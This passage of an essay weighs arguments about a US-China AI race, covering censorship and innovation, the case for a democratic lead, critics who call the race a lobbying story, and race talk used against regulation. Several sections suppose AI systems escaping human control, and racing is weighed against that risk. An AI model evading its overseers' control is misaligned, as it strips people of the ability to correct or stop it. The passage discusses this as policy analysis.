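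Frey and Osborne made a similar argument about China. A country that is behind can grow quickly by copying, they argued, and a government can organise copying, as the Soviet Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan showed. Invention is harder to organise because nobody knows in advance what there is to find. It depends on people being able to pursue controversial ideas, which a censored internet and pressure to conform discourage. They cited research linking approval of conformity and obedience to less disruptive innovation, and noted that none of the 100 most cited patents since 2003 came from China.

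The patent count is weaker evidence than it looks. Patents collect citations as they age, so a country that began inventing recently will do badly on a list based on citations even if its new work is excellent. Frey and Osborne also pointed to Japan, which many Americans in the 1980s expected to overtake the United States in computing. Japan failed even without heavy censorship, so they thought China would find it harder still. But if Japan failed for other reasons, its failure is no evidence that censorship matters. China also has more than ten times as many people, which makes the comparison weaker.

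Fear of the state is easier to document than the effect of that fear. Eva_B cited Jack Ma's temporary disappearance in 2020 as a warning to every Chinese technology founder. One reader of the essay replied that Ma's speech against regulators mattered as much as Alibaba's power, and that the founders of equally large companies, such as Tencent, had deferred to Beijing and been left alone. If that reader is right, a founder who keeps quiet about politics can still build whatever sells. That silence is bad for public debate but may not do much harm to engineering.

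By 2023 many Chinese start-ups were basing themselves overseas to find foreign investors and escape regulation at home, according to Toner, Xiao and Ding. Their founders also wanted to avoid American restrictions on Chinese companies, so the United States caused some of the emigration that people blame on the Chinese government.

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 was an obvious test of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. In a column the next month, which the Oman Observer also ran as *A Sputnik moment for AI?*, Acemoglu (2025) admitted that DeepSeek appeared to challenge his view but called it "far from conclusive proof" that innovation under extractive institutions could be as powerful or as durable. This is fair, since one company's success cannot refute a theory about centuries of economic history. But because the theory allows autocracies to do well for decades before they stagnate, it is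 of little use for predicting who will lead in AI in 2030.

China does not fit the theory neatly. Nicholas Bequelin describes in *Shooting the Suns* (The Ideas Letter, 2026) how the Chinese state invested heavily in education, used market reforms and selectively let in foreign capital and technology. The country therefore combines an extractive political system with an economy in which many people can get rich by inventing things, and it is hard to predict which will matter more for AI.

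Others think AI could break the link between freedom and prosperity. Wright (2018) argued that AI might let large, advanced countries make their citizens rich while still controlling them. Gardels (2026) goes further in *Why China Will Rule AI*, arguing that open societies are at a disadvantage.

### What the AI is for

A person can accept that China might build the best AI in the world and still deny that it would be leading in anything worthwhile. Michael Kratsios, then the US government's chief technology officer, took this kind of view in 2020, when he said that leadership by democratic nations had "never been more imperative" if they wanted technology to carry Western values (quoted in Hot Air, *China is the first surveillance superpower*, 2020).

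New America's *What Will Really Determine the Winner of the U.S.-China Rivalry Over A.I.?* suggests that the strongest country may be the one whose people have the most control over their own lives. A government that tracks its citizens everywhere would do badly by that standard, however good its software was. So would a country where companies' algorithms made most of people's decisions for them, so the standard doesn't automatically favour the West.

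The argument works best for narrow systems. If police buy software to pick out members of an ethnic minority in a crowd, greater accuracy makes the software more harmful. The argument is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the developer doesn't decide what most people do with it. Airbnb's customers, for example, benefit from Qwen regardless of how Chinese police use AI. But a developer can still train political censorship into an open model, and that censorship may then reach users abroad.

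China, too, uses AI for mixed purposes. A cancer patient whose doctor uses AI to find a tumour benefits even under a repressive government. Showing that China uses AI "mainly" for control would require comparing its uses by money, people affected or harm done, and none of the texts that make this argument includes such a comparison.

### The predictions of 2023

Eva_B is the easiest of these writers to check, because the essay contains definite forecasts:

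- Chinese language models would stay weaker than American ones, either because their developers lacked compute or because they had to satisfy the censors.
- If a Chinese company did release a powerful model to the public in China, it would cause a political scandal, and the government would shut it down and punish the company.
- Companies would keep tight control over who could use their models.
- The gap in chips would only widen. China was extremely unlikely to succeed in making advanced chips for data centres, or even to try properly, and would probably cut the money available for it.

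The essay presents weak models and a shutdown by the government as the only two outcomes. It leaves out a third, in which a company releases a strong model with imperfect censorship and the government tolerates it. This omission matters because new Chinese models now compete with Western ones in capability, according to CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models*.

Some of the essay's first readers were unconvinced, and one compared it to a sales pitch. This reader wrote that China had built 162 of the world's 500 largest supercomputers and could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Someone else answered that China had built most of those machines before the American export controls of October 2022. The critic replied that one of the top ten ran on Chinese-designed chips, and that controls that take effect slowly matter less if AGI is close. Other readers noted that Chinese companies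 could rent data centres abroad, and that investors were about to value MiniMax, a Chinese start-up building language models, at $1.2 billion.

The same critic charged Eva_B with believing China's stated preferences while ignoring its conduct, and compared the essay to assurances that Russia had no plans to invade Ukraine. The critic pointed out that China did a lot of research on large language models, in which it supposedly had no interest. The point about conduct is strong, but the charge isn't quite accurate. China had said since 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI, and Eva_B dismissed that as cover for the Party's real aim of staying in power. Eva_B's mistake was to take the draft censorship rules at face value but not the industrial plans.

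A later LessWrong post, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, lists the essay among the forum's failed predictions about China. One commenter defended it, arguing that China still lacked compute, that the Party still valued stability, and that Chinese labs were following American ones closely, as everyone had expected. But Eva_B had written that the American companies trying to build AGI had no direct competitors in China.

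## The case for securing the lead in democratic hands

Other people distrust the Chinese Communist Party just as much but expect it to be a serious competitor. They think AI will soon be powerful enough to determine which countries can defend themselves, and that China might build such AI first. They therefore want the United States, alone or with other democracies, to build it before China does and stay ahead.

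Their full argument has five steps:

1. AI becomes good enough to do AI research, progress speeds up, and a small lead grows into a large one.
2. The leading country uses its AI to develop weapons and industries that no rival can match, which gives it a decisive strategic advantage.
3. An autocracy with that advantage could make its rule permanent at home and dominate other countries.
4. Democracies therefore have to get there first.
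5. If they are far enough ahead, they can afford to slow down at the most dangerous moment and make their AI safe.

### Who argues for it

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. He thought the chance of anyone gaining one depended on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days, the first project will probably finish before anyone else has started, but if it takes decades, several projects could go through it at the same time. Bostrom did not urge any country to race for this advantage.

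Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), that the United States had to win the race to AGI because the survival of freedom and democracy was at stake. He expected China to make an all-out effort once its leaders understood what AGI could do.

Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. But the commission mentioned AGI only when recommending that the United States race for it, and gave no evidence of a similar Chinese effort.

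Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would rather have a coalition secure the lead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, even its worst adversaries would eventually be better off no longer competing with it. He hoped democracies would keep the upper hand in an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

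The Wall Street Journal opinion piece *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), published two weeks before Donald Trump's inauguration, urged him to secure a historic advantage for the United States and "the free world". Trump also wants to win, but his reasons have less to do with democracy. His administration's Action Plan calls for American dominance, and in September 2026 he declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei criticised treating AI as trade policy aimed at spreading American technology around the world. He wanted allies to share chips, defend each other and reject AI-powered repression.

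### Would a small lead grow?

Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a company can run many copies of it day and night, and each new model can help build the next. Aschenbrenner expected AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman AI roughly a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. He thought that at that pace, a country only a few months ahead could have far stronger AI than a rival that had just reached human level.

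*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this set of beliefs the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters think that once AI does most AI research, the gap between the leader and everyone else can only grow.

That is true only under certain conditions. Suppose a Chinese lab follows the same path as an American one, six months behind. At a steady pace, the gap is six months' worth of progress. If AI then makes research ten times faster, the American lab makes what would have been five years' worth of progress at the old pace in the six months before the Chinese lab's research speeds up too. But the Chinese lab is still only six months behind.

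More generally, if C(t) is the leader's ability at time t and the follower always trails by a period L, the gap in ability is C(t) − C(t − L), or roughly L times the current pace of progress. The gap therefore widens while progress accelerates and narrows when progress slows, for example because labs run short of chips or new ideas.

The lag can also change. Anthropic argues in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that labs with more compute can run more experiments and so discover better methods, which would put the United States further ahead. Theft would shorten the lag. Aschenbrenner thought American labs had such weak security that China could steal their methods or even a finished model, and then overtake them by taking less care. He wanted much tighter security at the labs. Some scholars cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

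The claim that AI will speed up its own development looks stronger now than in 2024. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. But this speedup doesn't show that the leader's advantage will grow, because Chinese labs can use AI for research too.

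### Could better AI defeat a nuclear power?

Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its soldiers had had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers but was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

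However, the coalition won with weapons it already had, which had taken decades to design and build. A superintelligence could design a better drone in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to manufacture it, and the army would have to buy it and learn to use it. According to Rendall and colleagues, sceptics including the political scientist James Fearon make this point. Aschenbrenner replies that robots would build the factories, and that the first superintelligences might win before then by hacking a rival's forces or using a small number of drones. Hacking is the more plausible way to exploit a short lead, because software doesn't have to be manufactured.

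Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why it should matter more than manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances. Amodei himself, arguing for denying China chips, warned that even if the United States and China had equally good AI, China's large industrial base could help it take "a commanding lead" (quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle*, 2025). But if industry matters that much, the United States could have the better models and still not dominate.

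Nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle. A country can have far better conventional forces and still be unable to dictate to a rival that can destroy its cities. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome this deterrent too. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

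Fearon disagrees, according to Rendall and colleagues, arguing that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The defender has the easier job because only a few of its weapons need to survive. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack in which Israel and its allies stopped "99%" of 300 missiles. That was a great success against ordinary warheads, but if the missiles had been nuclear, the other 1 percent could have destroyed three cities.

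Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict what a superintelligence could do, and suggest that people who speculate about it may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That uncertainty is a good reason not to rule anything out, but it doesn't make Aschenbrenner's scenario likely. A government would have to be almost certain of destroying every weapon before it attacked, and it could not test its plan in advance. A lead of a few months seems very unlikely to give it that confidence.

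### The case without a decisive advantage

People can want the United States to stay ahead without believing any of this. Anthropic describes the competition as an ongoing contest and says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. On this view, better AI brings gradual gains in weapons, intelligence, science and economic growth, and those gains are worth having even if China can still defend itself.

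Anthropic cites its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit weaknesses in software, as an example. With access to it, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure before the United States had the same tool for defence. Anthropic wants democracies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and thinks tighter export controls could achieve this. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs, so it would profit from those controls.

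This weaker case is much easier to defend, and some critics of the stronger one accept part of it. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough AI to deter aggression. But the weaker case also justifies less, because a country that can catch up after falling behind has little reason to gamble on a crash programme. Gradual gains also depend on how well a country uses its AI. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster, and China's strength in manufacturing gives it a good chance of doing so.

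### The danger of a dictator at home

The third step of the argument is that powerful AI might make it impossible to overthrow a dictator through a coup or uprising, which is how many dictatorships have ended. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police officers to obey them, and those people sometimes refuse. Aschenbrenner expects a dictator with superintelligence to have a robot army that always obeys, near-perfect lie detectors and AI that checks every citizen for dissent.

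This reasoning also applies to democracies, because an elected president with a robot army would not need the consent of soldiers either. Amadori and colleagues doubt that a state that won the race could keep its own political system stable. The 2024 commission's proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project could increase this danger, because it would give the executive branch control of the most powerful AI.

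The advocates know this. Aschenbrenner wrote that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist using it, and hoped that the American constitution would hold. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a sequel to his 2024 essay, ranks the entities he fears might misuse AI to gain power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first because it combines strong AI with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second, and he compares them to an immune system, which people need but which can attack the body. AI companies, including his own, are also on the list.

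Amodei has since proposed some safeguards. He wants the United States to ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic policing and put military ones under oversight by courts and lawmakers. He would also stop the government from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. People facing legal action by the government would have a right to AI at least as good as the government's. These measures would help, but lawmakers would have to pass them before a government had the AI it might abuse. Amodei himself complains that legislation moves far more slowly than AI.

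### How much worse would a Chinese win be?

Even if a Chinese win would be terrible, the case for racing depends on how much better an American win would be, how much racing changes the odds, and how much danger it adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing makes an American win 20 percentage points more likely at China's expense, but also adds 5 points to the chance that people lose control of AI. Racing is then worthwhile only if the difference between an American and a Chinese win is more than a quarter as large as the harm from losing control.

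Some people who fear uncontrollable AI think that difference is smaller than most Westerners assume. If the AI escapes control, it doesn't matter which country built it. The Chinese Communist Party, obsessed with keeping power, might be quicker than the US government to stop a system at risk of escaping control. If the AI does stay under control, the United States might not share the benefits widely, given how unequally it shares its wealth now.

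There are good replies to the first part of this. Officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news from their superiors, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl, and an American engineer who discovers a dangerous system has a better chance of telling the public and keeping her freedom. On the second part, Aschenbrenner says he trusts democracies because they let people disagree and correct mistakes, not because their values are better. He also points to China's record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs and the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms.

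His reply is convincing as long as elections and courts still work after the win. A bad American government can lose the next election, which matters a lot. But a decisive advantage could help a government avoid losing elections, so the case for an American win is strongest when the advantage is too small to make anyone's rule permanent.

### Spending the lead on safety

The last step makes the argument attractive to some people who are mainly worried about AI escaping control. Aschenbrenner argues that if China is two months behind, American developers will rush through the most dangerous period because they are afraid to lose. If it is two years behind, they can "cash in" part of the lead by stopping for six months while researchers check that a system is safe, or by moving a large share of their compute from making AI more capable to making it controllable.

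A country with a lead gives up less by pausing in this way. But Dan Wang estimates the current American lead at six to nine months, so a six-month pause would use up most or all of it. Routine precautions would slow developers less, though people disagree about how much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules people have proposed would slow American developers by perhaps 1 to 2 percent, which matters little to a country with ten times as much compute as its rival. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that this leaves out the time a company loses when its engineers have to coordinate with safety evaluators. The reply is plausible but gives no figure, and the lost time would have to be many times larger than the estimated slowdown to threaten a tenfold advantage.

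It is less clear that a leader would choose to use its lead to slow down. Amodei tested this in September 2026, when he published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn far more about what goes wrong from current models than they could from the models of 2023. He also argued that the United States would not lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Others saw the plan as a threat to that lead, and *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump against it.

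So far Anthropic has mostly given up small amounts of its lead. In early December it announced that it would wait 14 days before using new models to help build their successors, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Amodei opposes a pause by the United States alone and thinks the chance of China joining one is "very low", though he wants to try. He thinks it is more realistic that export controls will hold China back while the Party limits its own AI for fear of losing power. This resembles Tegmark's prediction, but it is in tension with Amodei's case for staying ahead, because there is less reason to hurry if the Party is afraid to build powerful AI.

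### What would China do?

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that the Americans will win the AI race. China would accept limits on dangerous AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs. He thinks Beijing would agree because it would know it could not win.

This assumes that China would neither attack before the deal nor refuse it. Aschenbrenner himself writes that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", since a country falling behind would have only a short time to disable its rival's data centres. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have started wars because they feared a rival was about to become too strong. They add that this might not happen here, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and attacking a nuclear power would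 be extraordinarily risky.

But the first of those reasons does not help Aschenbrenner much. If Chinese leaders think superintelligence is science fiction, they have no reason to surrender to a country that is about to build it. If they believe in it, they have a reason to accept the deal but also a strong reason to attack first. His plan works only if they believe the United States will build superintelligence but consider an attack hopeless or too dangerous.

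China would also have to trust the American promise, knowing that a country with a decisive advantage could break its word whenever it liked. Amodei's version offers even less reassurance, because in 2024 he wanted the coalition to promote democracy and perhaps to provide AI services that autocracies could not block. The Party would probably see that as a plan to remove it from power. In his June 2026 essay, he stressed that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, but members would still have to reject AI-powered repression.

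In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. Aschenbrenner responds to critics who prefer a treaty that a treaty between equals would be even less stable. If a few months' head start could be decisive, either side could win everything by cheating, so each would expect the other to cheat. This is a serious problem for a treaty only if a short lead is decisive. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, a side that cheated would gain much less, and both sides could take more time.

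The American lead also depends on politicians doing what the plan requires. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. Aschenbrenner expected the government to tighten security as AI became more powerful, but Washington has since loosened some controls on chip sales to China.

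## The case that the race is largely a Western story

Aschenbrenner and Amodei disagree about a good deal, but both think one country can gain an enormously important lead in AI. Other writers think "arms race" is the wrong description, and many of them add that American companies and officials keep using it because it helps them win contracts and avoid regulation. Either claim could be true without the other, since people can also profit from an accurate description.

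### What would count as winning?

In late 2019 Andrew Yang, a Democratic candidate for president, said in a debate that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now". Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, asked what the two countries were supposed to be racing towards. They described machine learning as a toolbox with uses ranging from recognising objects in pictures to composing symphonies. A country can have more missiles than its rival, but it is much less clear what being "better" at such a collection of tools would mean.

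Pascal and Hwang still wanted the United States to outpace its rivals in military AI, but they thought leadership also required shaping international rules, spreading AI's benefits and keeping the peace, all of which need some cooperation with China. They also expected AI to improve weapons only incrementally for the foreseeable future. That forecast looks poor now that Anthropic has a model that can find and exploit software weaknesses, but their question about the finish line is still a good one.

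Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), returned to the subject in May 2026 in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They point out that the Trump administration's Action Plan compares AI to the space race, which had an obvious end in the Moon landing, whereas a country that gets ahead in AI stays ahead only until its rival catches up. To win permanently, it would have to conquer the rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it indefinitely, or threaten it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think officials should stop talking about winning unless they want this, in which case they should say so openly.

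This is a good challenge to the Trump administration, which promises victory without describing it. It works less well against Aschenbrenner, who does describe how the contest might end, or against Anthropic, which also dislikes the word "race". Arbel and Tokson themselves think an American lead is worth having, much as it would be in any other global industry. They disagree with Anthropic mostly about how much a lead of a year or two is worth.

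Many critics compare AI with the atomic bomb. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. A commentator at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects that if American labs reach superintelligence, Chinese labs will follow closely unless the advantage is immediately decisive. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argued in the Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race* that neither country can achieve true dominance. Believers in a decisive advantage would reply that four years is a long time if AI is improving fast enough.

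### Ideas that leak

Arbel and Tokson argue that, unlike in an ordinary race, the leader in AI often helps its rivals advance, because they learn what works from its successes.

Their best example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It was the company's first reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected that giving a model more computing time for each answer would make it much better, but nobody outside the leading labs knew whether this would work on a large scale. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked. Competitors now knew where to put their effort, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

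Ideas also spread more directly. In 2017 Google published the network design that modern language models use, and OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the other's abilities. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot and MiniMax, used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Americans learn from China too. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1, and the American company Cursor built a coding model by adapting Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Graylin.

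Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept a lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. They think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, software that anyone can query and researchers who change jobs, whereas these two technologies depend on factories and on manufacturing skills that are hard to write down.

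But frontier AI runs on chips made with extreme ultraviolet lithography. A Chinese lab can copy an American idea within months and still lack the hardware to use it on the same scale. The argument about leaks is therefore strong for methods but weak for compute, and a lead in AI depends on both.

They also reject the idea that self-improving AI would give its owner a lasting lead. They argue that returns usually diminish as a technology matures, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the leader while others caught up. They wrote this shortly before the summer of 2026, when, according to Amodei, AI began to advance drastically faster. The shortages are real, but the case for diminishing returns looks weaker than it did in May.

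### Gains that both sides can share

Critics say that because most uses of AI are civilian, calling the whole field an arms race makes ordinary economic progress in one country look like a threat to the other. A new Chinese missile makes Americans less safe, but a Chinese doctor who uses AI to find tumours earlier does them no harm.

The leading company is also unlikely to take the whole market. A messaging app becomes more useful as more people join it, so an early leader can shut out competitors, but chatbots don't have this advantage. Customers can switch to a cheaper model fairly easily, and a Google engineer warned colleagues in an internal memo titled "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". Arbel and Tokson admit that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether a company could still build a durable advantage.

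Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, distinguishes four kinds of competition:

- **A simple race** has one finish line, such as a score on a test.
- **An arms race** involves secrecy and attempts to hold the other side back.
- **An innovation race** goes on indefinitely and can have many winners.
- **A platform race** depends on how many people build on a country's technology.

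He thinks Washington concentrates too much on tests and on denying China technology, while Chinese companies increasingly pursue innovation and platforms. This is somewhat unfair to Washington, because David Sacks wants the world to run on American technology, which amounts to a platform race.

The harder problem for the critics is military. A government that fears China may object to Chinese growth even if Americans also get richer, because a richer China can afford a larger army. General-purpose models also make civilian and military AI harder to separate. Graylin cites reports that American planners used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model, for the 2026 military operations against Iran.

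The same example supports the critics in another way. Graylin says the model was 20 months old by then because certifying a newer one for secret military work can take over a year. If the American military was fighting with a model that old, a lead of a few months at the frontier would have made little difference on the battlefield.

### How the story spread

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes the best-known version of the historical argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a 2025 draft, which Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that the story of the two countries racing to dominate the world through AI began as a fiction and largely remained one. He argued that a race needs more than one participant, and that people in China mostly did not describe AI in those terms.

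He was more specific in the version published in 2026. According to Rendall and colleagues, he concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance had been constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". This claim is about superintelligence, and it is consistent with China competing in AI more broadly. His conclusion also makes "American" a more accurate label than "Western", because European governments, though they want to be competitive in AI too, have done much less to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence.

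In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues followed this with *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on how technology companies and their allies used the story to influence American policy. Transformer's investigation, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, draws mainly on the same research. One of the paper's co-authors wrote the article and another edits Transformer, so the two count as one body of evidence. That evidence consists of congressional testimony, company filings, advertisements, donations, earlier news reports and interviews with China specialists.

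In one of its examples, from 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". That same year, the defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank paid for an article in The Atlantic that described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

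Defence companies had the most direct interest. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that whichever country integrated new technology into warfare fastest would win, and Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir's chief executive said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would, and the company won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. This does not prove that the warnings led to the contracts, because the Pentagon might have wanted the software anyway.

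Under President Biden, many of the people who spread the idea had a different motive. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo describes how officials who had worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI came to focus on China. They feared that if China reached AGI first, it would use it as a strategic weapon. They also believed AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, so they concluded that they had to slow China down.

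Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about global catastrophes, funded two of the research centres that appear to have influenced these officials. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also Transformer's main funder, as the site discloses. Some of the most influential believers were afraid of AI rather than trying to sell it, so it is too simple to say that Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race.

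The commercial explanation fits the export controls of October 2022 especially badly. These controls were the most important policy to come out of the race story, and they cost American chip companies sales in China. Nvidia called such controls "misguided", and a trade group whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed tightening them. Anthropic supported controls, which also hurt its Chinese competitors, but the industry as a whole did not get the policy it wanted.

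Trump's advisers kept the story of a race but used it to argue for selling chips instead, partly because several of them doubted that AGI was close. Because the same story can be used to justify opposite policies, it is a poor guide to either. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

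### Using the race against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, explains how talk of an AI race is used to argue against regulation. The argument, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," is that a country should give up safety oversight now to win the race, then write the rules later from a position of strength.

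He says the sacrifice makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers down significantly, and the lead adds more to national security than the missing safeguards take away. He rejects all three assumptions. Against a lasting lead, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months.

One of his examples is OpenAI's submission to the White House in March 2025, when the government was preparing its Action Plan. The company warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state AI laws could be burdensome and undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government instead. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document and found that OpenAI invoked China to support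 every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data, which have no obvious connection to defending the country.

Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the United States would lose to China without it. That argument apparently persuaded the House, but the ban did not become law.

The effect of race talk in California is equally hard to measure. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety tests for powerful models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since raised over $100 million to support candidates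 friendly to the industry and to oppose policies that it says help China.

Abiri goes too far when he suggests that good regulation often speeds up innovation. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules, and its findings may not apply to language models. But his argument doesn't need this claim. If safeguards delay developers only a little, the race is a poor reason to give them up. Graylin adds that people who give the usual warning, that China won't slow down if America does, ignore how heavily China already regulates its AI industry.

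Evidence from China partly supports the word "mutual" in Abiri's title. When Chinese regulators completed their rules on generative AI in July 2023, they dropped the blanket licensing in their draft, and the government said it wanted to support the technology. But they kept the registration, security assessments and political content rules, so Beijing loosened its rules much less than American lobbyists are asking Washington to.

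### How the story could come true

Many critics worry most that a false belief in a race could start a real one by creating a security dilemma. Chinese leaders who see AI mainly as a way to make factories and hospitals more productive might respond to an American drive for dominance by spending more on powerful AI and keeping more of their work secret. Americans would then take this response as proof that they had been right. Arbel and Tokson call the belief in a race a "hyperstition", meaning a belief that comes true because people act on it.

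There is a little evidence of this happening. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when Washington released its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The effect is plausible, but this is one remark at one meeting. It is also difficult to separate the effect of American rhetoric from the effect of American actions. Chinese leaders would notice American companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres even if nobody in Washington mentioned a race.

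Ó hÉigeartaigh describes another way race talk could be dangerous. Some Americans want to win because they expect superintelligence, while others think that is fantasy but want to lead in an important industry. Both groups support many of the same policies, so a rival can't easily tell which group is in charge and may prepare for the more frightening one. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders within each country had disagreed wildly about how destructive the weapons were.

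Neither government acts as if it fully believes in a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that the rivalry lacks the secrecy and strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales. Washington would be unlikely to sell chips to its rival if it thought AI would soon decide who rules the world.

The critics often compare the AI race to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, American defence officials and politicians warned that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy used the warning in his successful 1960 presidential campaign. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four such missiles, while the United States had dozens. The Americans went ahead with a huge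 build-up anyway. Partly in response, the Soviets also built many more missiles, and by about 1970 they had overtaken the United States.

The closest parallel is Altman's warning about a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. In both cases, people who stood to gain from higher spending described a secret foreign programme that outsiders could not check. Rendall and colleagues see the lobbying as part of an older pattern, in which groups with privileged information and a stake in confrontation exaggerate foreign threats.

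However, the missile gap was a false claim about numbers in a real arms race. The Soviets were building missiles to use against the United States, and their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting about weapons he did not have. Correcting the numbers did not end the rivalry. Claims about AI are also harder to correct, because satellite images can reveal missiles but not a lab's plans or the quality of its unreleased models.

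### The rivalry behind the story

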